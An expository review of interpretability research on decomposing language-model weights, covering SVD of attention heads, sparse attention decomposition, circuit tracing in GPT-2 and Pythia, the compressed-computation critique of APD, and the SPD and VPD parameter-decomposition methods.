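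Researchers can't directly check whether singular vectors match features in a language model, but they can test a prediction that follows if they do. SVD splits a head's attention score for two tokens into a sum of terms, one for each pair of singular vectors. If the singular vectors match features, and the two tokens contain only a few of the features the head uses, only a few terms should be large. This is called sparse attention decomposition. It describes how the head behaves on particular tokens, so the QK matrix can still have the highest rank possible for a head.

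Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked for it in GPT-2 Small, where each head has 64 terms. They ran the model on 256 prompts from the indirect object task, with sentences like the one about Mary and John. For each score, they discarded the largest group of terms that added up to zero or less, treating it as noise. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. Text unrelated to the task gave similar results.

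The number depended on what a head does:

| Head | Job | Singular directions used |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Attends to the previous token | Mainly one |
| 8.6 | Helps later heads avoid the repeated name | About six |
| 9.9 | Copies the correct name | A larger set, with some recurring often |
| 3.0 | Finds an earlier copy of the same token | Many |

Head 3.0 is an exception. To tell whether two tokens are identical, a head should compare them along as many directions as it can, so its ideal QK matrix would act like the identity. Such a matrix has equal singular values and arbitrary singular directions, so SVD would find no meaningful directions in this head even without superposition.

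The counting rule can also make a score look sparse when it isn't, because positive and negative terms cancel. Suppose 33 terms equal 1 and 31 equal −1. The total is 2, so the rule treats 62 terms as noise and counts only two as used by the head, although all 64 are the same size.

Later work improved the measurement. A head's attention depends on how one score compares with the others, so a large term that is the same for every source token has no effect. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore introduced relative attention, the score for one source token minus the average score for the rest. It splits into singular terms just as the original score does. Franco and colleagues then measured sparsity as the square of the terms' average size divided by their average square. The result is 1 if all n terms are equally large and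 1/n if only one is non-zero. This measure is 1 in the example with 33 and 31 terms, so cancellation doesn't affect it.

In the toy model, this measure behaved as predicted. When the tokens contained one pair of features that a trained head used, almost all of the head's relative attention came from one term. With two such pairs, the contributions of the terms were less sparse, and with none they were hardly sparse.

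### Evidence from Pythia and GPT-2

Pythia-160M is a small language model whose developers saved copies throughout training. Franco and colleagues gave these copies one prompt from the indirect object task and examined 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the task. Relative attention became much sparser during training, along a curve similar to the toy model's. By the end, the largest one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full relative attention. Some heads remained much less sparse, which might mean they were using more features. Most heads in GPT-2 also needed few terms over 128 prompts.

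Cancellation can distort the rule behind these counts, so the sparsity measure and its control matter more. For the control, the researchers kept Pythia's singular values but rotated the singular vectors at random, and the sparsity vanished. A few dominant singular values therefore can't explain the sparsity, since the rotated matrices had the same singular values. In the trained model, the largest contributions often came from some of the smallest singular values. Small singular values also proved important in BERT.

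A stricter control is possible. This one keeps the singular values but rotates the vectors, which produces a different QK matrix whose terms no longer add up to the head's real scores. It shows that the trained vectors are special compared with random ones, but not that SVD picks out better directions than other exact decompositions of the same matrix. To test that, the researchers would have to split the head's own matrix into other sets of rank-one parts and measure their sparsity.

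A sparse score also does not show that a singular vector matches a single feature. If a head reads the average of two similar features, such as words for lawsuits and words for prisons, either feature produces one large term. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors in real models may point in directions where many features cluster. They did not examine features in the language models and rely on other studies for evidence that the singular vectors are interpretable.

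*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, provides some of that evidence. It studied the signals that earlier parts of a model write along a head's singular vectors. Most of these signals used just one singular direction. A language model described each signal from passages that activated it, and a judge applied the description to those passages and to random ones. A signal passed if the judge accepted its description significantly more often on the activating passages. On the indirect object task, 63 per cent passed in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The researchers say this test separates signal from noise and doesn't measure how good a description is, yet more than two thirds of the signals in Gemma failed it.

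### More features than the head has dimensions

The toy heads described so far had enough dimensions for the pairs they had to recognise. Franco and colleagues also trained heads with five dimensions on up to ten pairs. The pairs with the highest targets still got their own singular vectors, but those with the lowest targets shared the singular vector with the smallest singular value. The head could not distinguish the features on that vector, so it could match a feature from one pair with a feature from another. The same happened with ten dimensions and up to 20 pairs.

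The researchers emphasise that most singular vectors still correspond to one feature, but most features do not have a singular vector to themselves. With ten pairs and five singular directions, at most four pairs can have their own direction, so at least six have to share. Likewise, a head with 64 dimensions and 640 pairs could have 63 readable directions, with the other 577 pairs sharing the last one. This also makes the results from Pythia harder to interpret, because its largest contributions often come from small singular values, and in an overloaded toy head the surplus features share the direction with the smallest singular value.

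The reply to the rank argument therefore depends on how many features a real head uses, which is unknown. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) independently found the same limit in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They trained toy heads to find a token by two known variables, each with several independent components. They compared how queries and keys vary together when one variable matches and when it doesn't, then applied SVD to the difference. This gave the right number of components as long as both variables fitted into the head. When they didn't fit, the head represented them in superposition and the count was wrong.

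In Llama 3.1-8B, the method found features with very different numbers of dimensions. Categories such as fruits and animals took up one dimension each. In prompts that listed the contents of several boxes, the order of the boxes usually took up two or three dimensions, and the identity of the relevant item took up nine or ten. One singular vector can't represent a ten-dimensional feature, though a group of them might span it. The method doesn't reveal how many features a head uses, because the researcher has to specify each one in advance.

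### Many heads, one residual stream

The theorems and the toy model describe a single head. GPT-2 Small has 144, and they all read from a residual stream with 768 dimensions. If each head used just three pairs of features that no other head used, there would be 864 features, too many to all be perpendicular, so features that are perpendicular for one head may interfere in another. Heads in different layers might reuse the same directions for different features, but the toy model can't show whether they do.

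Having many heads may also reduce interference. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, constructs models that split information about which tokens belong together across several heads, and argues that this helps when the residual stream is short of dimensions. But dividing work among heads could make a single head harder to interpret. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) proposes that several heads can jointly implement one unit of attention, and cites a constructed case in which two heads together implement five units. In such a case, each QK matrix contains parts of several units, and its singular vectors need not match any of them.

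## Computations spread over several layers

Factorising a single weight matrix cannot recover the whole of a mechanism whose weights are spread over several matrices. For example, if two attention heads jointly implement five units of attention, no factorisation of either head's matrix can recover a whole unit. This is the second main objection to SVD and NMF, and it would apply even if no features were in superposition.

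Suppose a residual stream has one coordinate for an input a and another for an output b. Two successive MLP layers each read a and add ½ReLU(a) to b, so together they compute ReLU(a). SVD of either layer's matrices cleanly recovers one direction that reads a and one that writes to b. But each layer is only half of the mechanism, and its weights don't show that the other half exists.

### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

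Braun and colleagues built two toy networks to test whether attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) can recover such mechanisms. Each network receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and should return x + ReLU(x) for each. Every input has a fixed random unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and the network reads each output along the same vector. The stream already carries x, so the MLP only has to add ReLU(x).

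The first network has one MLP layer with 50 neurons. A single neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so a simple solution would compute the ReLU of 50 inputs exactly and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this simple solution and used combinations of neurons to compute each function. The researchers call this compressed computation.

They ran APD with 130 components for the 100 functions, because some components always fall out of use during training. To see which neurons a component uses for input i, they multiplied how strongly input i affects each neuron by how strongly that neuron affects output i. For each function, they found a component that used the same neurons as the original network.

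They also tested the components by deleting half of them at a time. This barely changed the output as long as the components for the active inputs remained, but the error rose sharply when the deleted half included those components. The separation was incomplete, because some components also carried part of a second function, and deleting them raised the error whenever the input for that function was active. APD also activated a fixed number of components for each batch of inputs, which sometimes forced it to spread one function over several components.

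The second network splits the 50 neurons into two MLP layers of 25. APD started with 200 components and again found some that matched individual functions, now with neurons from both layers in the same component. Factorising a single layer's matrix could not return such components. However, the results had more imperfections than with one layer, and more components represented two functions instead of one.

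APD still favours mechanisms that stay in one layer. Its measure of simplicity adds up the ranks of a component's weight matrices. Each MLP layer has an input and an output matrix, so a mechanism with rank one in each matrix has a total of two if it uses one layer and four if it uses two, even if it computes the same thing. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this and would prefer a measure that doesn't depend on how a network divides its work between layers.

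### Stacking the matrices first

An obvious fix is to stack the layers' weight matrices into one matrix before factoring it. In the two-layer network, each MLP has a 25 × 100 matrix of weights from the 100 inputs to its 25 neurons. Stacking the two gives a 50 × 100 matrix, and each of its singular directions can involve neurons from both layers.

Stacking can even separate features that each layer mixes. Take two features and two layers with two neurons each:

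```
layer 1 = | 1  1 |      layer 2 = | 1  -1 |
          | 0  1 |                | 0   1 |
```

The columns are 45 degrees apart in layer 1 and 135 degrees apart in layer 2, so SVD of either layer returns blends of the two features. In the stack, the columns become (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, −1, 1), which are perpendicular because the overlaps in the two layers have opposite signs and cancel. The columns also differ in length, so SVD of the stack returns the two features exactly, each with a list of its neurons in both layers. If layer 2 had the same weights as layer 1, the columns of the stack would still be 45 degrees apart. Over many layers, overlaps with unrelated signs should partly cancel, so stacking will often help somewhat.

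But stacking doesn't remove the rank limit. One layer of the two-layer network has at most 25 singular directions and the stack has at most 50, for 100 functions. For a typical input, the highest possible cosine similarity with a singular direction rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. In GPT-2 medium, stacking adds no directions if a single MLP matrix already spans the 1,024 dimensions of the residual stream. A stack of the first MLP matrices from all 24 layers would have 98,304 rows, one per neuron, but still at most 1,024 singular directions. One-sided NMF could return more factors, but, as with the pentagon, the weights alone would not be enough to identify the right ones.

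Stacking also fails when one layer builds on another. Suppose layer 1 reads a and writes b, and layer 2 reads b and writes c. A stack of the two input matrices contains a and b as separate directions, so SVD returns two unrelated terms. Joining layer 1's output matrix to layer 2's input matrix links them at b, but leaves out a and c. Multiplying the matrices connects a to c, but positive and negative routes between them can then cancel. The researcher has to know what kind of mechanism to expect before choosing an arrangement. APD avoids this choice because each component includes weights from every matrix and is scored during training by its effect on the output.

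### What the toy network really computes

The evidence that APD can do this comes largely from the compressed computation networks and is now disputed. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue that the one-layer network doesn't compute 100 functions with 50 neurons in any useful sense. They first argued this in a forum post in June 2025. Heimersheim, who helped develop APD, is a co-author.

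Their argument starts from the random input directions. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly perpendicular, and a typical pair has an overlap of about 0.03. If one input is active with strength one, the residual stream therefore also adds about 0.03, positive or negative, to each of the other 99 outputs. The MLP can reduce the error by cancelling this noise, so its real target is

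ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E

Here I is the identity matrix, and the columns of W_E are the input directions. The mixing matrix M mixes the other inputs into each output's target. The researchers replaced the original network with an equivalent MLP trained directly on this target, which let them change or remove M.

They compared each version with a simple solution that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the other 50. Ignoring an input gives an average squared error of 1/6, or 0.167, so the simple solution averages 0.0833 per input. With sparse inputs and M set to zero, the trained network did no better than this. It did better with the original M, and a random symmetric M gave almost the same results as the original.

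Bhagat and colleagues tested whether M had only helped training find a good solution that would also work without it. They took a network trained with M and continued training it on clean targets, and its error immediately returned to that of the simple solution. They also varied the typical size of M's entries from 0 to 0.08. The error fell until about 0.03 and then rose. Braun and colleagues had chosen a stream of 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the simple solution there, and this width happens to produce entries of about 0.03.

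The trained weights followed M closely. The neurons' input and output directions lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by M's eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, and the product W_out W_in preserved about 50 of the 100 leading directions and strongly weakened the rest.

A simplified case, in which only one input is active and no weight into a neuron is negative, suggests why. A negative input then switches off every neuron, while a positive one passes through the ReLUs unchanged. On positive inputs, the MLP therefore acts as a single matrix, W_out W_in, of rank at most 50, and its target is I + M. If M is zero, all 100 singular values of the target equal 1. The MLP does best by reproducing any 50 of them, which gives the simple solution's error of 0.0833. If M isn't zero, some singular values are larger than others, and the MLP can reduce its error by keeping the largest 50.

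The researchers found that the trained input weights were mostly non-negative, so they tried to construct the network by semi-NMF. They factored M into two matrices and used the non-negative one as the input weights. The result beat the simple solution over a range of sizes of M, with a similar rise and fall. But its error was still higher than the trained network's and its weights were less sparse, so semi-NMF explains only part of the trained solution. Factorisation is usually used to interpret existing weights, but here it was used to build a network's weights from the task.

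The critique weakens the claim that APD recovered 100 known mechanisms. Braun and colleagues took one mechanism per function as the correct answer, but the network responds to each input at only about 70 per cent of the right strength, and its weights are organised around roughly 50 directions of M. APD's components may still be the shortest description when inputs arrive one at a time, as the columns of a small matrix can be. The deletion tests still show that the components are largely separate, but not that the network had learned 100 separate computations.

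Bhagat and colleagues report experiments only on the one-layer design, but the two-layer network uses the same kind of random input directions, so its targets contain the same mixing term and the same doubt applies. The two-layer experiment still shows that APD can group weights from two layers into one component without explicit instruction. Braun and colleagues also tested APD on a network that computes a gated trigonometric function. They coded this network by hand, so its mechanisms don't depend on training.

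The critique also does not show that computation in superposition is impossible. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* constructs a one-layer MLP that uses superposition to compute, approximately, the logical AND of every pair of inputs. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that for a broad class of problems, computing m features this way requires at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. Networks trained on such a task might be a better test for APD. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks with a limited number of neurons on the pairwise AND problem.

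### Channels between attention heads

Other researchers keep the separate factorisations and look for links between their parts. This is easiest for attention heads, because one head's output reaches a later head through the residual stream with no activation function directly between them.

Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for how strongly a later matrix W₂ reads what an earlier matrix W₁ writes:

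score = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found this score too noisy in GPT-2 Small. Heads that were known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

They therefore applied SVD to the earlier head's OV matrix and scored each term separately. For a single term σuvᵀ, the singular value cancels and the score becomes ‖W₂u‖ / ‖W₂‖, which measures how strongly the later matrix reads the direction u. A random direction in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would score about 0.036.

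The test case was again the indirect object task, which uses sentences about Mary and John. Earlier work had found four "inhibition heads" that stop a later head, 9.9, from attending to the repeated name. In each inhibition head, one singular term scored much higher with head 9.9 than the other terms did. In head 8.6, this term scored five standard deviations above the average. Two terms of head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, also had unusually high scores with the inhibition heads. But the method found no such term for the link between a previous-token head and an induction head, where the previous-token head affects the induction head's keys.

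To test whether the links mattered, Merullo and colleagues deleted single terms from the weights and measured head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated name. Deleting the best-linked term usually reduced this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, although deleting head 7.3's term had little effect. Single deletions often have weak effects in GPT-2, so a second experiment, which kept only one term in each inhibition head, is more informative. Keeping the best-linked term left a difference of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the full model, while keeping the term with the largest singular value left 0.04.

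They then replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its linked direction, which bypassed whatever the head had attended to. In head 8.10, one sign of the multiple suppressed the first name in the sentence and the other suppressed the second, regardless of what the names were. So the direction encodes a name's position rather than the name itself. Random heads and other singular directions did not have this effect.

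Makelov and colleagues had warned that changing activations in a subspace can give misleading results. To address this, Merullo's team swapped activations along the linked directions between pairs of prompts with opposite answers. This removed 97.5 per cent of the difference between the two names' scores, but changed the model's answer in only 35 per cent of cases. On the same two measures, Makelov's baseline achieved −8 and 0 per cent, while a vector optimised for the task did somewhat better than the singular directions, with 111.5 and 45.1 per cent. The singular directions therefore carry much of the relevant signal.

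The same channel helps explain a failure on longer lists. The researchers wrote prompts that name several objects and then repeat all but one, which the model has to supply. They set the inhibition heads' outputs to points in a space spanned by three linked directions. Different regions of this space made head 9.9 attend to different positions in the list, but with nine or ten objects the regions became small and fragmented. Choosing the region for the correct position raised accuracy with three objects from 64 to 86 per cent. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 per cent, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four. The researchers had to know the answer's position to choose the region, so the experiment shows that the channel controls the model's choice but does not give the model a way to find the answer itself.

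Merullo and colleagues also looked for new links using weights alone. One term of head 8.3 had an especially high composition score with head 9.9, and head 8.3 tended to attend to words that could plausibly continue the text. But adding the term's output direction to the residual stream changed head 9.9's attention inconsistently, and they could not determine what the link does. A high composition score shows that one head can influence another, but not when this happens or what it is for.

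### Tracing circuits along singular directions

Franco and Crovella's 2024 work on GPT-2 Small uses data from the start. They begin with an attention head that gives more than half its attention to one token, and use sparse attention decomposition to find the few singular directions that account for the head's attention score for that token. They then measure how much each earlier head contributed along these directions, and keep the smallest set of heads that supplies at least 70 per cent of the total. They repeat the process from those heads to trace a circuit backwards through the model, which requires only one run of the model per prompt.

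The researchers traced 256 indirect object prompts, starting from three heads that copy names. The most frequent connections involved 21 heads. An earlier study had identified 16 heads that could have appeared in the trace, and 11 of them were among the 21, which gives a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. The other ten heads are not necessarily mistakes, since the earlier study may have missed some that matter. When the researchers traced whole residual vectors instead of selected singular directions, they missed most of the known heads.

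They tested individual connections by removing or doubling the earlier head's contribution along the selected directions. As controls, they used an equal number of the head's other singular directions. Removing the contribution along the selected directions usually made the correct name less likely, and doubling it made the name more likely. However, removing some connections into head 9.6 reduced its attention, as expected, but improved the model's answer. The interventions were small, and the residual vectors at the receiving head before and after a change generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

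These tests are stronger evidence for the connections than for the choice of directions. The control shows that the selected space matters more than other parts of the same QK matrix, but rotated directions within that space would pass the tests equally well.

In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* (2025), Franco and Crovella stated the aim more exactly as finding the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. The method found circuits that performed about as well as those from existing techniques, without needing a second set of prompts for comparison. It also found signals that control attention sinks, which are tokens that many heads attend to when they have little else to attend to.

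A 2026 version by Franco and colleagues pairs each earlier component with each singular direction and estimates how much every pair raises the head's share of attention. It then removes the most important pairs until the share falls below a threshold. The resulting circuits for the indirect object task are much smaller:

| Model | Components, 2025 | Components, 2026 | Connections, 2025 | Connections, 2026 |
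|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

Because most signals now use a single singular direction, these circuits depend more on the axes SVD produces than the 2024 circuits did. The threshold guarantees only that the traced signals are enough to explain a head's attention, so their effect on the model's answer needs a separate test. Removing them changed performance on the task more than removing random signals did.

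### Why links are not yet mechanisms

These methods show in detail how attention heads pass information to one another, which no factorisation of a single matrix could do. But SVD fixes the parts before they are linked, so linking them does not necessarily recover the whole mechanism. If one singular direction serves two mechanisms, every link through that direction includes both. Grouping several directions into a subspace can't separate functions that share a direction.

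It is also unclear how many links make up one mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, the 2026 method found different circuits depending on which name came first. When the correct name came second, four heads marked it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", which head 9.9 used to find it. When it came first, the same head relied on more general cues. This could be one mechanism with two kinds of input or two mechanisms that share a head. Tracing alone isn't enough to tell which, but one could at least use Braun and colleagues' criterion to compare the lengths of the two descriptions.

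The largest gap in these traces is the MLPs. The 2024 traces left them out, and the 2026 method includes the signals that MLPs send to attention heads but not the causes of those signals. In one example, Gemma-2 2B completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The trace showed that MLP 17 wrote a signal that led a head in the next layer to attend to "Dallas", but not how the MLP produced that signal. SVD of the MLP's matrices alone would not explain this, because the activation function doesn't preserve singular directions.

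Finally, tracing a circuit does not show that it can be removed from the weights without harming other behaviour. Most of the experiments changed activations only on prompts from the task under study. Merullo and colleagues did delete terms from the weights, but the inhibition heads are also active on ordinary lists, so removing those terms could impair the model on much more than sentences about Mary and John. A full description of the mechanism would have to include those other uses.

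Methods that choose components by their effect on the output still need to identify how those components interact. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), one component of a query matrix responds strongly to forms of the verb "to be" but often makes no difference to the output. It can affect attention only if an earlier token activates a matching component of the key matrix, so explaining the attention requires both components.

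## Decomposing a language model's weights by what they do

Like SVD, two successors to APD split each weight matrix into rank-one parts, but these parts don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix's rank. Researchers train the parts on data so that each input needs only a few of them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the first method, SPD, and tested it on toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in April 2026 by a larger team that included all three, applies a stricter version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a small language model.

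### Rank-one parts without SVD's rules

SPD writes each weight matrix as

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

This looks like an SVD with the singular values multiplied into the vectors u, but the researcher chooses the number of terms, C, which can exceed the rank of the matrix, and the directions can lie at any angle to one another. Each term is called a subcomponent because it belongs to a single matrix, whereas a parameter component may combine terms from several. Rank-one terms also save memory: for a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, while an APD component takes one for each of the matrix's roughly 2.4 million weights.

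Infinitely many sets of terms add up to W, so SPD needs another way to choose among them. It gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on every input. A subcomponent with importance 0 meets Braun and colleagues' condition for an inactive component, so one can remove it, wholly or partly, along with any other inactive ones.

APD had used gradients to estimate which components matter. SPD instead trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict g from v·x, the amount of the input that the subcomponent reads. It then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

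m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays whole, one with g = 0.95 can lose up to 5 per cent, and one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and whole. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions together. It penalises any difference between the masked and original outputs, any difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents, and high values of g.

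The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows how this favours the true mechanisms. Suppose only feature 3 is active, with strength 1, and random masks shrink the mechanisms of the other features to 0.4, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 of their size. The output is still (0, 0, 0.69, 0, 0), so those four can have importance 0 and the total importance is 1. If we use the two singular terms instead and halve the second, the output becomes (0, 0, 0.43, 0.26, 0), which wrongly includes some of feature 4. Both singular terms are needed, so the total importance is 2.

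### SPD on networks with known mechanisms

SPD started with 20 subcomponents for the trained version of this network. Five of them each learned one column of W, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The average cosine similarity with the true columns was 1.000, and the average length was 0.993 times the correct length. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the figures were 1.000 and 1.010. APD's columns had come out too short because its simplicity penalty acted on the size of the weights. SPD avoids this cause of shrinkage by penalising only importance.

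They then inserted an identity matrix, which passes the hidden vector on unchanged, into the middle of both networks. APD failed on this version. SPD again recovered the columns of W, and in the smaller network it split the identity into two subcomponents, equal to its rank. The network needs both for almost every input, so they count as one mechanism of rank two. As with SVD, their directions are arbitrary.

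The results are less settled for the network that handles 100 functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat and colleagues dispute that this network is an example of computation in superposition. SPD found 100 subcomponents in the MLP's input matrix, one per function, but treated the output matrix as a single block of rank 50 that every input uses. APD had divided the same output matrix into 100 parts, which *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes to a badly chosen setting for the number of active components. But SPD also splits the block into about 100 parts if the penalty on importance is too high. The reconstruction error rises when this happens, which gives the researcher some warning.

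SPD also worked when the neurons were spread over two or three layers, although the results varied with the random seed. For each function, it found subcomponents in the input matrices of all the layers. It did not join these into one component, but the researchers could group them because they knew which function each belonged to.

### Worst-case ablation

Random sampling rarely produces the most harmful masks. When the researchers moved from toy networks to language models, they found that an optimiser could choose masks within the permitted ranges that made the output worse than chance. VPD therefore trains on such masks as well as random ones. At each step, an optimiser adjusts the masks by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible, and training then changes the subcomponents and their importances to reduce that error.

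One benefit is that explanations of different inputs can be combined. Suppose one set of subcomponents reproduces the output on one text and another set does so on a second. If the subcomponents outside each set are harmless on its text in any combination, the two sets together will still give the right output on both texts. The same rule excludes cheats such as Braun and colleagues' collection of unrelated expert networks.

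But requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose 100 inactive mechanisms in superposition each add noise to an output, half +0.03 and half −0.03. The total is zero, but an optimiser that deletes all the negative ones raises it to 1.5. In VPD's evaluation, the researchers make the optimiser use the same masks on a whole batch of texts so that it can't exploit chance noise like this. They have no firm answer to how robust a decomposition should be.

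VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important too often. A rank-one subcomponent can serve two unrelated purposes, one when v·x is positive and one when it is negative, and some decompositions showed signs of this. GPT-2's singular direction with fire at one end and ice at the other has the same form. Splitting such a subcomponent in two doesn't change the total importance, since each input still needs only one of them. If a subcomponent is important on n tokens, the new penalty multiplies n by log₂(1 + n). This gives about 666 for one subcomponent that is important on 100 tokens, but about 567 in total for two that are important on 50 tokens each, so splitting lowers the penalty.

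### Results on a four-layer language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies VPD to a transformer with 67 million parameters, which the team trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. The model has four layers, a residual stream 768 numbers wide and six attention heads per layer. The researchers decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embeddings. They gave the method 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. The average token needed 205, or about 2 per cent of those in use.

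SVD of the same matrices would give up to 18,432 terms, so VPD used fewer parts in total although it was free to use more. In the second layer, it used only 15 subcomponents for the query matrix and 48 for the key matrix, far below their maximum rank of 768. It used 848 across all six matrices in that layer, and no matrix had more subcomponents than its maximum rank. The totals for the first and last layers are high enough that a single matrix there might exceed that limit. So in this model, VPD's main advantage over SVD may come from choosing better directions rather than from having more of them.

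The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of original training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All | 2.72 | 82 |
| Unneeded ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12 |
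| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8 |

With only the 205 or so needed subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as the original model did after an eighth of its training. It does better when the other subcomponents are randomly shrunk than when they are removed, so together they still contribute something.

Worst-case masks do more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so masking some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts makes the model far worse than uniform guessing. The researchers want more robustness than this, though not against unlimited optimisation.

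### Comparison with transcoders

The team compared VPD with transcoders, wide networks trained to imitate MLP layers with only a few of their units active at a time. The team replaced all four MLP layers at once. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them.

But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train to match each layer's activations. When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. Transcoders that received the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. But the same transcoders raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each received activations altered by earlier transcoders' errors, while VPD's figures hardly changed between the two tests. The researchers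 conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of reproducing what each MLP does.

VPD also kept about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents in use, by a slightly different count from the one above, when given between half and four times the original number. The number of transcoder units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. In a per-layer transcoder with 4,000 units, 57 per cent of the units had more than one close match in a version with 32,000, which suggests that the larger version had split them. The corresponding figure for VPD was 2.7 per cent.

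The researchers measured interpretability by showing a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, then asking it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than those trained on the final output, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. This cut-off improved VPD's scores drastically, and the researchers justify it by noting that it hardly changes the model's loss.

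Cho and colleagues' caution about high scores also applies here. Shi and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. The VPD team reports no control of this kind for its interpretability scores.

### Attention across several heads

The query matrices of a layer's six heads form one large matrix, and so do the key matrices. A VPD subcomponent of either large matrix can therefore span several heads, and most in the second layer do. This alone is weak evidence that a computation is distributed over heads, because SVD of the same matrix would also return directions that span several heads.

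Ablation provides better evidence. In this layer, one query subcomponent is important on 97 per cent of tokens and one key subcomponent on almost 100 per cent. Together they make heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect.

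The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and brackets. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. VPD can represent such sharing directly. If u_Q and v_Q belong to a query subcomponent and u_K and v_K to a key subcomponent, the pair adds

(v_Q·x)(u_Q·u_K)(v_K·y)

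to the score between a receiving token x and a source token y, apart from a rotation that depends on their distance. Each query subcomponent can combine with any key subcomponent. SVD of a head's QK matrix pairs each query direction with exactly one key direction, so it would have to describe the two behaviours with separate, perpendicular query directions.

The query subcomponent for forms of "to be" combines with one key subcomponent that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there". These pairs detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", mostly in a single head. They aren't very precise, and the "it" pair often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

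### How many parts one prediction needs

To trace a single prediction, the team searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still produces it. They tested "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They found a set of six when the search kept only the selected subcomponents and tested no other masks. Four carry information about "princess" forward to "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

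The six subcomponents raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, well above the full model's value. But when an optimiser could vary the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included worst-case masks returned 150 subcomponents, but such masks still lowered the probability to 0.443 with these. The six are enough to produce "her", but the model also uses many other parts, some of which compete with or suppress other answers.

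*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* warns that other methods that learn masks probably underestimate circuits in the same way. The warning applies to Ahmad and colleagues' pronoun result on GPT-2, because they did not run a worst-case test on the directions they left out.

The larger set isn't a complete explanation either, because the lines between subcomponents show how strongly one affects another on this prompt, but not what function connects them. In an MLP, each subcomponent of the output matrix depends on many neurons, each of which may combine several subcomponents of the input matrix. The team found early signs that these interactions are simpler than they could be, but had not yet worked out what the interactions compute.

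### Editing an emoticon by hand

If a subcomponent has one function, editing it should change that function and little else. The researchers tested this on emoticons such as :) and ;). They found six subcomponents in one MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon. In one of these, they kept the input direction and replaced the output direction with one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

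For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters, small additions to the same weight matrix, to make the same change with few side effects. With ten training examples, the adapters had fewer side effects than the hand edit on the text around emoticons, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, the adapters had fewer side effects than the hand edit on both.

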